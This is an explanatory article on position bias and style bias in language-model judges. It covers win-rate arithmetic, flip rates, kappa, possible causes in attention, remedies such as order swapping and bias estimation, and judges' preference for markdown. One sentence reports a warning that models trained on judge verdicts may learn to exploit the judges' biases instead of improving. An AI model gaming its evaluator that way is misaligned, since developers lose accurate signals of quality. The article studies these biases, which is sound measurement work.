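# Position bias and style bias in language-model preference judging, and what a panel of proprietary multimodal judges can correct

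## What is preference judging by language models, and when is a preference a bias?

A language-model judge is a language model used to evaluate answers written by other models. Researchers use such judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and because open-ended questions rarely have an answer key that a simple program could check replies against. In preference judging, the judge compares two answers and picks the better one. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash are familiar judges, though both are now old.

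Judges also respond to things that have little to do with quality. A judge may favour whichever answer comes first (position bias), or the one that is longer, tidier or warmer (style bias). A common precaution is to add a second judge from another company and report that the two agree. How reassuring their agreement is depends on how one defines bias, and the right definition is not obvious.

### One comparison from start to finish

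Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the general procedure as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the material to evaluate, C is the context around it (chiefly the instruction), ⊕ joins the two into one input, P is the model, and E is the output, such as a score, a label or a choice. In pairwise judging, x is a prompt with two answers to it.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a case in which GPT-4 compared two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-3.5 wrote one and the small open model Vicuna-13B wrote the other, both as bulleted lists of advice. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to be impartial and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They also told it to ignore the answers' order and length, explain its choice briefly, and finish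 with A or B for the winner or C for a tie. GPT-4 picked GPT-3.5's answer as the more detailed. When the researchers swapped the two answers, it picked Vicuna's, again as the more detailed.

They count a win only when an answer wins in both orders, so they scored this comparison as a tie. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still uses the same wording for the instruction, including the warning about position.

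A single verdict means little, so researchers combine many into a win rate, usually counting a tie as half a win: (wins + ties/2) / comparisons. The treatment of ties can noticeably change the result. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a newly trained model had 18 wins, 2 losses and 4 ties against its predecessor, for a win rate of 20/24, or 0.833. Excluding the ties would raise it to 18/20, or 0.900.

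The alternative to pairwise judging is to show the judge one answer at a time and ask for a score, often from 1 to 10. Scoring needs fewer judgments at scale, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Six models make 15 pairs, and thirty make 435. It also removes the chance to favour the answer shown first, though a judge's preference for long or warm answers can affect scores as easily as verdicts. However, it can miss subtle differences between two answers, and Zheng and colleagues expected scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts whenever the judge model changes. Earlier work reviewed by Gu and colleagues found that pairwise verdicts were closer than scores to human verdicts.

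Some verdicts go into leaderboards, and others help developers decide whether to keep a new version of a model. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare a retrained model with its base version on 999 prompts, and the retrained model won 508 times. The comparison was meant to check that training had done no damage, so a near-even split was a good result.

Verdicts have the widest effect when they become training data. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using a judge to score several candidate answers to each prompt, labelling the highest scorer "chosen" and the lowest "rejected". It then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a model likelier to produce the chosen kind of answer. To guard against length bias, it discarded pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. *FinTrace* (2026) filtered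 its training pairs using pairwise verdicts from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the order randomised. A judge's quirk that would misplace a model or two on a leaderboard can, in training data, become the way a model writes. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that models may learn to exploit the judge's biases instead of improving.

### The 2023 study behind the practice

Others had tried using language models as judges, but Zheng and colleagues were the first to test the practice systematically, and they introduced much of its vocabulary. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions in eight categories, including writing and maths, and each question has a follow-up. Six models answered the questions. GPT-4, other model judges and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. The people cast about 3,000 votes. A second dataset came from Chatbot Arena, a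 public website where visitors put one question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply.

In a well-known result, GPT-4 agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the voters agreed with each other. On first-turn questions, with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, and two humans agreed 81% of the time. With ties included, the rates were 66% and 63%.

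Both comparisons are weaker than the headline figures suggest. The 85% agreement covers only 859 of 1,343 votes, because it excludes every case where either side called a tie or where GPT-4's verdict changed when the order of the answers was swapped. The remaining cases are easier to judge. Agreement also depended heavily on which models were being compared, ranging from about 70% for well-matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones.

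The figure for agreement between humans is lower than it might be for an arithmetical reason, which the researchers point out. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees (33%), but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people (67%). When the researchers measured agreement with the majority vote instead, individual humans matched it 90% of the time and GPT-4 85%.

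The study named three biases and one weakness:

- **Position bias.** The researchers asked GPT-3.5 each question twice to get two near-equal answers, then had judges compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 on 23.8%.
- **Verbosity bias.** They padded 23 answers by rephrasing a numbered list and putting the copy in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 fell for the padding 91.3% of the time, GPT-4 8.7%.
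- **Self-enhancement bias**, now more often called self-preference. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. The researchers thought the data too thin to call this a bias.
- **Poor grading of maths.** GPT-4 passed a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution to look at.

Those percentages describe earlier judges. Current judges range from almost no position bias to a marked preference for one position. *MindTailor* (2026) still uses the human figures from 2023, 63% and 81%, as its reference point for models that did not exist when those people voted.

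### Three standards for calling a preference a bias

Every judge has preferences, because its job is to choose between responses. Calling a preference a bias means claiming that it departs from some standard, and researchers measure that departure in three ways.

One way to test a judge for bias is to give it two answers with the same content, since it should have no systematic preference between them. The two GPT-3.5 answers above are such a pair, as are two answers that differ only in tone or layout. This method needs no human labels, but the answers must be truly equal, and a rewrite for tone can easily add or lose a fact. It also tests the judge where bias is most likely to affect the verdict. In 2023, GPT-4 was consistent on 98.8% of pairs when a strong model's answer was compared with a weak model's, so a bias that decides near-ties may hardly matter when one answer is plainly better.

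When human labels are the reference, a judge is biased if it rewards some feature more than people do. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly different evaluators favoured various traits across 10,000 conversations, on a scale where 0 means no link between the trait and the verdict. Structured formatting scored between 0.22 and 0.26 for four sets of human votes and 0.29 for the judge GPT-4-Turbo. By this standard, only the judge's excess over the human scores is bias, because people favour structured formatting too. The excess can be large. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), human readers preferred stories from reasoning models 55.2% of the time, and the automated judge did so 98.3% of the time.

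People often have no single shared preference. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes three software-engineering datasets in which several people had scored each item. In one of them, six raters used a scale from 0 to 4, and their ratings for nearly half the items differed by two points or more. The median of such ratings can hardly be treated as the correct score. The paper also sets a human baseline by scoring each rater against the others, and the best judge from each original study scored below that baseline overall.

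One standard is a **verifiable right answer**, which exists for maths, code and some factual questions. A judge that picks the wrong answer to one of these has made a mistake, whatever anybody prefers, but a mistake alone does not show bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* therefore counts a bias only where the judge had first got the comparison right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes a similar point about self-preference. A judge that votes for its own wrong answer may find the problem too hard, so the fair test is whether it votes for its own wrong answers more often than for equally wrong ones by another model. This standard is the clearest but also the narrowest, because most of what people ask a chatbot has no verifiable right answer.

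The three can conflict over a single verdict. Suppose someone asks why a loaf of bread did not rise, and mentions mixing the yeast with water at 70 °C. One answer reads: "You killed the yeast. Use water at about 35 °C." The other reads: "Thanks for the details, and well done for baking your own. The hot water killed the yeast, so try about 35 °C next time." A judge picks the second answer, and makes the same choice on hundreds of such pairs.

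Suppose a judge prefers the more polite answer in pairs where both answers are correct and have the same content. If equal content makes the answers equal, this preference is a tone bias. If the standard is correctness, these pairs can't reveal a bias, because both answers are right; a test would have to check whether the polite answer still wins when it is wrong. If the standard is human preference, the result depends on whose preferences are used. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, an analysis of votes on the Chatbot Arena site, found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, though it notes that the cheerful answers may also have been better. In the experiment behind *Mind the Style* (2026), people who used a friendly chatbot and people who used a direct one showed no significant difference in preference. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026)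 works with separate groups of users, some of whom want warmth and some of whom want no small talk.

Users may want courtesy in an answer, and if they do, a judge that ignores it is flawed. A finding that a judge "prefers polite answers" is therefore incomplete without a standard to compare the judge against and a statement of whose preferences set that standard.

### Random error and systematic bias

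A judge's verdict on a pair of answers depends on the real difference between them, any bias the judge has, and random error. Random error varies from run to run, so averaging over n runs shrinks it in proportion to 1/√n. Averaging does not reduce bias, because bias shifts the verdict in the same direction every time.

Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments amplifies position bias, because repetition reduces the random variation in the judge's choices but not its preference for one slot. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, that answer wins 65% of the time with three votes and 75% with eleven.

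*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found this pattern in a test of 21 judges, run at temperature 0 to remove most of the randomness from their output. Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, but it had the worst position bias of the group. It favored the answer in one slot about 69% of the time, when an even split would be 50%. A researcher who checked only whether verdicts were stable would have ranked it among the best judges. Changing what triggers the bias can help, for example by swapping the order of the answers. Adding a judge with a different bias can also help, which is the hope behind a panel.

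### Agreement, kappa and rank correlation

Studies report how well a judge matches humans using a few different statistics, which can give very different impressions of the same verdicts. This table uses invented numbers to show how. Four models are each compared with the same baseline model on 100 prompts, and a human and a judge each decide every comparison, with no ties.

| Model | Wins according to the human | Wins according to the judge | Judge too generous / too harsh | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
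|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 90 | 8 / 8 | 84% | 0.11 |
| Q | 50 | 50 | 8 / 8 | 84% | 0.68 |
| R (effusive) | 40 | 56 | 16 / 0 | 84% | 0.69 |
| S | 20 | 20 | 8 / 8 | 84% | 0.50 |

Raw agreement is the share of comparisons in which both evaluators give the same verdict, and here it is 84% in every row. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance: κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two evaluators voted at random at their own usual rates. Both evaluators prefer model P 90% of the time, so random votes would match in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. The observed 84% is only slightly higher, so kappa is 0.11. For model Q, chance agreement is only 50%, so the same 84% gives a kappa of 0.68.

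When one label dominates, kappa can be very low even though the evaluators agree on almost everything. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) therefore omits kappa and reports other coefficients.

Rank correlation compares how the human and the judge order the models, not their individual verdicts. Spearman's version is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. The human's order is P, Q, R, S and the judge's is P, R, Q, S, which gives ρ = 0.8. If the judge had overrated every model equally, the order would have stayed the same and ρ would have been 1.

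The judge's errors in row Q cancel out, so the win rate is right. In row R, all its errors favour the model, enough to lift it above a model that the human ranked higher. Yet agreement is identical in the two rows, and kappa is, if anything, slightly better for R. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) similarly concludes from real judges that accuracy or correlation with humans can conceal a particular judge's peculiarities. Finding a bias therefore requires checking the direction of the errors.

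Published figures also need care because two statistics in one table may not cover the same comparisons. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues report 83.2% agreement with humans for GPT-4o but a kappa of only 0.451, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. Chance can explain only part of the gap, because if chance agreement is one third, as they suppose, 83.2% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.75. Most of the rest probably arises because their agreement figure leaves out the pairs that humans called ties, while the kappa seems to include them.

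In their comparison of benchmarks, GPT-4o nearly matches Google's newer Gemini 3.1 Pro on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, scoring 83.2% against 84.9%. The gap is much larger on JudgeBench, where the labels mark which answer is objectively correct: GPT-4o scores 66.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.4%.

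## How much does the order of the answers matter, and does swapping them fix it?

Reversing the order of two answers changes about 2% of some judges' verdicts and about 80% of another's. Running every comparison in both orders exposes this bias and stops it from favouring either model in an average win rate, but it does not produce a sound verdict on the pairs where the order decided the outcome.

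### Flip rate, consistency and direction

Suppose a judge compares models X and Y on 100 prompts. It sees each pair of answers in both orders and must always name a winner.

| Result across the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| X wins both times | 45 |
| Y wins both times | 30 |
| The first slot wins both times | 20 |
| The second slot wins both times | 5 |

The **flip rate** is the share of pairs on which the winner changes with the order, here (20 + 5)/100, or 25%. **Position consistency** is the remaining 75%. X wins 65% of comparisons when its answer comes first (45 + 20) and 50% when it comes second (45 + 5). A researcher who ran only one order would report either a clear lead for X or a tie, depending on the order. The average of the two win rates is 57.5%.

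The flip rate doesn't show which slot benefits. Researchers call a preference for the first slot primacy and a preference for the second recency. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, combined the two into a score they call preference fairness. If the first slot wins both times on p pairs and the second slot on r pairs, the raw score is r × r/(p + r) − p × p/(p + r), which simplifies to r − p. In the example it is 5 − 20 = −15. Dividing by the number of pairs gives −0.15, on a scale from −1 (always the first slot) to +1 (always the second).

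Norman and colleagues, who tested 21 judges, define position bias as how far the share of verdicts won by the first slot is from one half. In the example, the first slot wins 65 times when it holds X's answer and 50 times when it holds Y's, for 115 wins out of 200. That is 57.5% (which matches X's win rate only by coincidence), so the position bias is 0.075.

Opposite reversals cancel out in both of these scores. Over 100 pairs, a judge that favoured the first slot on 12 and the second slot on another 12 would score zero, despite a flip rate of 24%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini comes close to this on MT-Bench, where its position bias is only 0.013 but its verdict changes with the order on 13.7% of pairs.

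When a judge always names a winner, position bias should never exceed half the flip rate, because a pair that flips can move the first slot's share of wins by at most half a pair. Some published figures exceed this limit. Norman and colleagues report a position bias of 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which means that one slot wins 69% of verdicts, but their flip rate of 0.189 allows at most about 59%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also exceeds the limit, with a position bias of 0.125 and a flip rate of 0.122. Random variation between runs cannot explain this, because both judges give almost identical verdicts when a run is repeated, but ties might. If a tie counts as a verdict that the first slot failed to win, a judge that favors neither slot and ties 20% of the time gives the first slot 40% and scores 0.10. The flip rates are safer to compare, and Qwen 3 8B still has the highest on MT-Bench.

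Random variation can also reverse a verdict. Shi and colleagues checked for this in a study of 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. They sent a sample of prompts three times each, at a temperature of 1, and recorded how often a judge gave its most common answer. They concluded that random variation could not explain the position bias of capable judges. They also found that the same judge often favoured different positions on different tasks.

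### Why one slot might attract a judge

One proposed cause of position bias is causal attention in the transformer, the type of neural network behind these judges. Attention lets the internal representation of each word draw on those of other words, and causal attention limits this to earlier words. The second answer's representation can therefore draw on the first answer's, but not the reverse.

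The effect grows with more layers of attention. If each of three consecutive passages draws equally on itself and each passage before it, the third is an even mix of all three after one layer. After two layers, the mix is 61% the first passage, 28% the second and 11% the third, because the second passage had already absorbed some of the first. Real attention weights are uneven and depend on the content, so this example shows only the direction of the effect. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Xinyi Wu and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that causal attention favours earlier positions.

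Position encoding, which gives a transformer the position of each word, can have the opposite effect and favor the second answer. Many models use an encoding that tends to weaken attention between distant words, and the second answer is usually closer to the end of the prompt, where the judge writes its verdict.

A third possibility is that the judge may be more likely to write "A" when the prompt labels the answers "A" and "B". A swap test cannot distinguish this label bias from a preference for the first slot, because the label "A" stays with the first slot when the answers trade places. Separating the two requires a test that swaps the labels but keeps the answers in the same order. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), a different paper from the 2024 study of the same title, cites the JudgeSense benchmark, in which eight of nine judges fell into an "always A" pattern on pairwise tasks.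 Either label bias or a preference for the first slot could explain that pattern.

Zarei and colleagues ran an experiment that challenges all three. They had four open-weight models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, keeping every summary to about 10% of its article's length. Four judges then compared the summaries in both orders and could not call a tie. The article came before the two summaries in one layout and after them in the other. Each figure below is the percentage of 1,200 pairs for which the judge chose the summary in the same position in both orders.

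| Judge | Article first: first slot | Article first: second slot | Article last: first slot | Article last: second slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7 | 17.3 | 10.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 40.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 12.3 |

In seven of the eight cases the judge favoured the summary next to the article, though for GPT-OSS-120b with the article last the margin was only one point. The change was clearest in DeepSeek-V3.1, which strongly favoured the first slot when the article came first and the second slot when the article came last. The labels were the same in both layouts, so a fixed preference for "A" cannot explain the switch, and neither can a constant preference for the start or the end of the prompt. Some mixture of the proposed causes might explain it, but the experiment measured only the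 models' verdicts, not their internal workings.

In this experiment, the other judges favoured the answer next to the article, but GPT-4o-mini favoured the second slot in both layouts, so the pattern is not a general rule.

### Why recent measurements disagree

Soumik calls position bias "negligible" in current judges, but other work from the same year finds judges whose verdicts depend heavily on order. The results differ mostly because the researchers asked the judges to compare different things.

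Soumik gave five judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50 pairs of identical answers and allowed ties. The score was the share of verdicts for the first slot minus the share for the second. No judge scored above 0.04, or a net two pairs out of 50. But a judge can recognize identical texts and call a tie. The test therefore shows that these judges rarely pick a slot when the answers are obviously the same, but not what they do with two different answers of similar quality, which is the harder and more common case.

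Soumik's own results suggest that order matters for real answers. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, GPT-4o called a tie 4% of the time in a single order. When Soumik ran both orders and counted every disagreement as a tie, the share rose to 21%, which implies that order affected roughly one verdict in six. Soumik distinguishes this "position sensitivity" from position bias, a consistent preference for one slot.

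The most extreme result comes from *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), which had three judges compare 1,000 pairs of news summaries from an older dataset, SummEval, in both orders. The prompt put the article first, allowed ties and required a single-letter reply. The verdict of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose the second slot both times on 794 of those pairs and the first slot both times on one. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found a flip rate of only 12.3% for the same model.

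| Study | What the judges compared | Ties allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soumik | Identical answers | Yes | Net preference for a slot of 0.04 or less |
| Norman and colleagues | MT-Bench answers | Yes | Verdict changes on 3.5% to 18.9% of pairs |
| Zarei and colleagues | Summaries of matched length | No | Same slot wins twice on 24% to 53% of pairs |
| Zhang and colleagues | SummEval summaries | Yes | Same slot wins twice on 11%, 30% and 80% of pairs |

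Three differences could explain the spread: whether the judge may call a tie, how close the answers are, and which judge does the work.

**Allowing ties usually did not make the judges more consistent.** Zarei and colleagues repeated their comparisons with an "Equal" option. Outright reversals became rarer in seven of eight settings, where a setting is one judge with one layout. But the judges now sometimes called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other. Counting both kinds of inconsistency, disagreement between the orders rose in six of the eight settings. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, outright reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs, but another 26.4% switched between a tie and a winner.

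With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 used the tie option on only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its disagreement rate rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, and its share of verdicts for the first slot rose from 75.6% to 84.5%. Just mentioning a tie had changed its choices between the two summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 also had a tie option in the SummEval test, and it still chose the second slot.

**How close two answers are in quality matters, though it is hard to measure.** In the 2023 MT-Bench study, GPT-4 was far more consistent when a strong model faced a weak one. Shi and colleagues likewise found that the quality gap between two answers strongly affects position consistency, while prompt length has little effect. However, they calculated the gap from the judges' own verdicts. A model's win rate was its consistent wins plus half of its ties and half of its reversed pairs, and the gap was the distance of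 that rate from 50%. Every reversal therefore pushes the gap towards zero, so part of the relationship is built into the formula. With a flip rate of 40%, for example, the gap cannot exceed 30 points even if one model wins every remaining pair.

Zarei and colleagues measured the similarity of the summaries without relying on the verdicts, by comparing their embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning. Average similarity was 0.876 for pairs on which a judge flipped and 0.868 for pairs on which it was consistent, a negligible difference. This does not refute the claim that close calls cause reversals. All the summaries covered the same articles at the same length, so there was little variation to detect. Similar wording also doesn't guarantee similar quality, since one of two nearly identical summaries can get a crucial fact wrong.

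On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, Norman and colleagues found that the typical judge flipped about twice as often as on MT-Bench, with a median of 17% against 9%. The increase depended on whether the judge could solve the problems. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the correct labels 68% of the time, and its flip rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B agreed 66% of the time, and its flip rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each agreed about 96% of the time, and their flip rates fell to 2.2% and 2.0%. The flip rate therefore depends on whether the particular judge can see the difference between the answers, so a pair that is a close call for GPT-4o-mini can be easy for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

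**Position bias varies widely between judges, even on identical material.** On the SummEval pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the same slot in both orders 106 times, GPT-4o-mini 300 times and Claude Haiku 4.5 795 times. Newer models are not always better. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, had a flip rate of 11.4% on MT-Bench, compared with 7.8% for GPT-4.1 from the year before. Norman and colleagues switched off or restricted the built-in reasoning of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these figures may not describe them in normal use.

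However, no judge has the same flip rate in every test. Moving the article raised GPT-5-mini's flip rate from 27.1% to 48.6%. GPT-4o-mini is steadier: with the article first, it flipped on 28% of Zarei and colleagues' pairs and about 30% of Zhang and colleagues', and it tended to favour the second answer in both experiments. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap between 12% and 80% remains unexplained, because the two tests differed in task, prompt and reply format, and nobody has varied these one at a time. A developer who wants to know how order affects a judge needs to run the swap test on the actual task with the actual prompt.

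### What the remedies fix, and what they cost

**Randomising the order** takes the least computation of the remedies, because it needs only one judgment per pair. It gives each model the first slot about half the time. This is essential when a dataset stores its answers in a fixed order. The standard loading script for RewardBench, a benchmark of chosen and rejected answers, always puts the better answer first, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score 100%. Norman and colleagues shuffled the pairs for that reason.

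Randomising the order cancels position bias on average, but the order still affects individual verdicts. In the example with models X and Y, the expected win rate for X is the balanced 57.5%, but the shuffle decides all 25 unstable pairs, which alone gives X's score a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If the verdicts are used as training data, a quarter of the labels are random.

**Averaging both orders** doubles the number of judgments and removes that extra noise. X gets 45 wins plus half of 25, which is 57.5 again. This is still not the win rate an unbiased judge would give. X wins 60% of the 75 stable pairs, and giving each model half of the rest pulls the total towards 50%. An easily swayed judge can therefore make two models look more alike than they are. Longer lists need more orderings. Shi and colleagues needed p orderings to put each of p answers in every slot once.

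**Recording a tie on disagreement** also takes two judgments. If a tie counts as half a win, it gives the same win rate as averaging. The two methods differ when a researcher needs a label for each pair or scores the judge against labels that contain no ties.

Soumik's results on LLMBar show how much the tie rule can lower measured accuracy. In each pair in this benchmark, one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from .734 in a single order to .623 with the tie rule. The drop came from how ties are scored, not from the judge becoming worse at telling the answers apart. Suppose the judge is right in both orders on a share C of the pairs and changes its verdict on a share F. If the better answer is equally likely to come first or second, a single judgment is right on C + F/2 of the pairs, because half of the unstable verdicts favor the better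 answer. The tie rule turns the unstable verdicts into ties, which are always wrong on LLMBar, so accuracy drops to C. A loss of 11.1 points therefore implies that GPT-4o changed its verdict on roughly 22% of the pairs. Half credit for ties would have put its score back at about .734.

All five judges lost accuracy on LLMBar under this rule, from 1.5 to 11.1 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost the least, although it was one of the most order-dependent judges in Norman and colleagues' tests. This is another sign that order dependence varies greatly with the task.

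On MT-Bench the same rule did no harm and sometimes helped. There, 24% of the human labels in Soumik's sample were ties, so an extra tie had a fair chance of being right. For GPT-4o, the rule corrected 39 verdicts and spoiled 30, a difference that chance could easily produce. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4.7 points, though some of that gain may reflect a more realistic number of ties, since only 4% of its single-order verdicts were ties. The tie rule makes sense for a leaderboard that gives half credit for ties or a pipeline that sends doubtful pairs to a person, but it makes little sense for a test where one answer must be right.

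Some researchers try to make the judge more stable before they swap. Soumik combined the swap with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with humans rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, compared with 58.8% from swapping alone. Soumik credits the richer prompt with making verdicts more consistent across the two orders, because ties after swapping fell from 33% to 12%. In the published counts, though, the richer prompt seems to have made Claude more decisive without making it much less sensitive to order. Claude already called ties on 24% of pairs in a single order, and asking for reasoning cut that to 4%. Swapping then added about the same number of ties, 33 with the plain prompt and 36 with the richer one. For both Gemini judges, the richer prompt led to slightly more ties after swapping.

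Zarei and colleagues combined an "Equal" option with "reflection", in which the judge writes an analysis of each summary separately, without naming a winner, before comparing the two on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. The combination reduced disagreement between the orders by 44% to 65% relative to judging by criterion with neither measure, but that baseline was often less stable than asking for an overall preference. Compared with a forced choice of overall preference, the combination reduced disagreement in seven of eight settings. In the eighth, GPT-4o-mini with the article first, disagreement rose from 28.0% to 36.0%.

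The combined method made verdicts more stable, but the judges picked a winner less often. When shown the summaries in both orders, they answered "Equal" both times on 51% to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner both times on only 9% to 29%. A judge that always answered "Equal" would be perfectly consistent but useless, so Zarei and colleagues recommend reporting the share of pairs with a stable winner alongside the rate of disagreement. They had no human labels, so their results cannot show whether the more stable verdicts were better.

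**Estimating the bias and subtracting it** is a statistical alternative. Zhang and colleagues describe each pair with two numbers: θ, the judge's preference for X on its merits, and β, the pull of the first slot. The log-odds that the judge prefers X to Y are

- 2(θ + β) when X comes first, and
- 2(θ − β) when X comes second.

The sum of the two lines divided by 4 is θ, and their difference divided by 4 is β. A single order gives only θ + β, so no amount of data from one order can separate the quality of an answer from the advantage of its position.

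Their estimate of β for Claude Haiku 4.5 was −2.35. For two equally good summaries, that means odds of about 110 to 1 in favour of the second slot, leaving ties aside. The odds were about 3 to 1 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.2 to 1 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The sizes of these biases are less certain than their directions. In a simulation where the true β of a biased judge was 2.0, the method estimated it as 1.40. No correction can recover much from a pair where the judge answers "second" in both orders, because the pair shows how strong the bias is but gives almost no information about which summary was better. Other methods change the attention mechanism, but Shi and colleagues point out that these need access to a model's internals, so they can't be used on closed models such as GPT-4o.

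**Telling the judge to ignore the order** is easy but unreliable. In the 2023 comparison about business etiquette, GPT-4 had such an instruction and still favoured the same slot both times. Some practitioners warn that the instruction can backfire. None of Soumik's nine strategies tests this by running the same judge with and without it. The closest evidence is that a harmless-looking change of wording involving the "Equal" option strengthened DeepSeek-V3.1's bias. This makes the warning plausible, although the instruction was different.

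The verdicts that survive a swap at least form a coherent ranking. Zarei and colleagues looked for circular preferences, in which a judge prefers summary A to B, B to C, and C to A. Among sets of three summaries with a stable winner in every pair, at most 1.7% were circular. Such sets could be scarce, though, and DeepSeek-V3.1 produced only 117 of a possible 800 when the article came first.

Swapping the answers controls only for their position, so a judge can choose consistently across both orders and still be inaccurate. A judge that always picks the longer answer, for example, will pick it in both orders and pass the swap test.

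## How far do formatting and length sway a judge?

To detect a preference for layout or length, researchers have to vary these while keeping the content of the answers fixed. In one such test, four of five judges from 2024 and 2025 clearly preferred answers with markdown formatting (headings, bullet points and bold text) to the same content in plain prose. The evidence on length is less consistent. Judges strongly preferred longer answers in some experiments, but showed almost no such preference in one.

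### The same content in two layouts

Between April and June 2025, Soumik tested five judges on 50 questions, ten each from maths, coding, factual knowledge, instruction following and creative writing. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an answer to each question in markdown and again in plain prose. The judges compared the two versions in both orders and could call a tie, which was the expected verdict because the content was the same. The score for each judge, averaged over the two orders, is

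style score = P(prefers markdown) − P(prefers prose).

The score runs from −1 to +1, and ties count for neither side. A judge that chose markdown 80% of the time, prose 10% and a tie 10% would score +0.70.

| Judge | All topics | Maths | Coding | Factual | Instructions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.85 | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
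| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +1.00 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.55 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.15 | +0.40 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

GPT-4o leaned towards markdown for factual questions and towards prose for creative writing. It looks almost neutral overall only because its preferences on different topics cancel out. Each topic score is based on just 20 judgments, so small differences within the table mean little.

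All five judges scored lowest on creative writing. That makes sense if they are partly responding to readability, since a numbered list can make a calculation easier to follow but does little for a story. Some of their preference for markdown might therefore be justified.

Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather read and use. They picked markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Llama's figure understates its preference for markdown because it called a tie on about a quarter of the pairs, which the humans never did. When it named a winner, it chose markdown about 96% of the time. Excluding ties, GPT-4o chose markdown 57% of the time, the same as the humans.

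Two people and 30 pairs are a weak basis for a human standard. The margin of error on the 57% is about 13 points either way, and one of the two readers had designed the experiment and could see which version was in markdown. The two agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce, so they showed little shared preference for the judges to match. The small sample alone can't explain the gap, since even a true human rate of 70% would leave Gemini 2.5 Pro 27 points too high, but a wider group of readers might like markdown more than these two did.

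A judge's style score also depends on the text used to measure it. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) had three newer judges, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, compare a plain answer with the same answer preceded by a bullet point. A software fault had cut some of the answers to a few words. The measured preference for the bullet changed with the length of the text and in one case reversed.

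Ballı also quotes Soumik's style scores as 0.76 to 0.92, well above the current range of 0.10 to 0.76. Soumik added the reversed pairs during a revision. Before that, the markdown version always came first, so some of the apparent preference for markdown may have been a preference for the first slot.

### Padded answers and truncated answers

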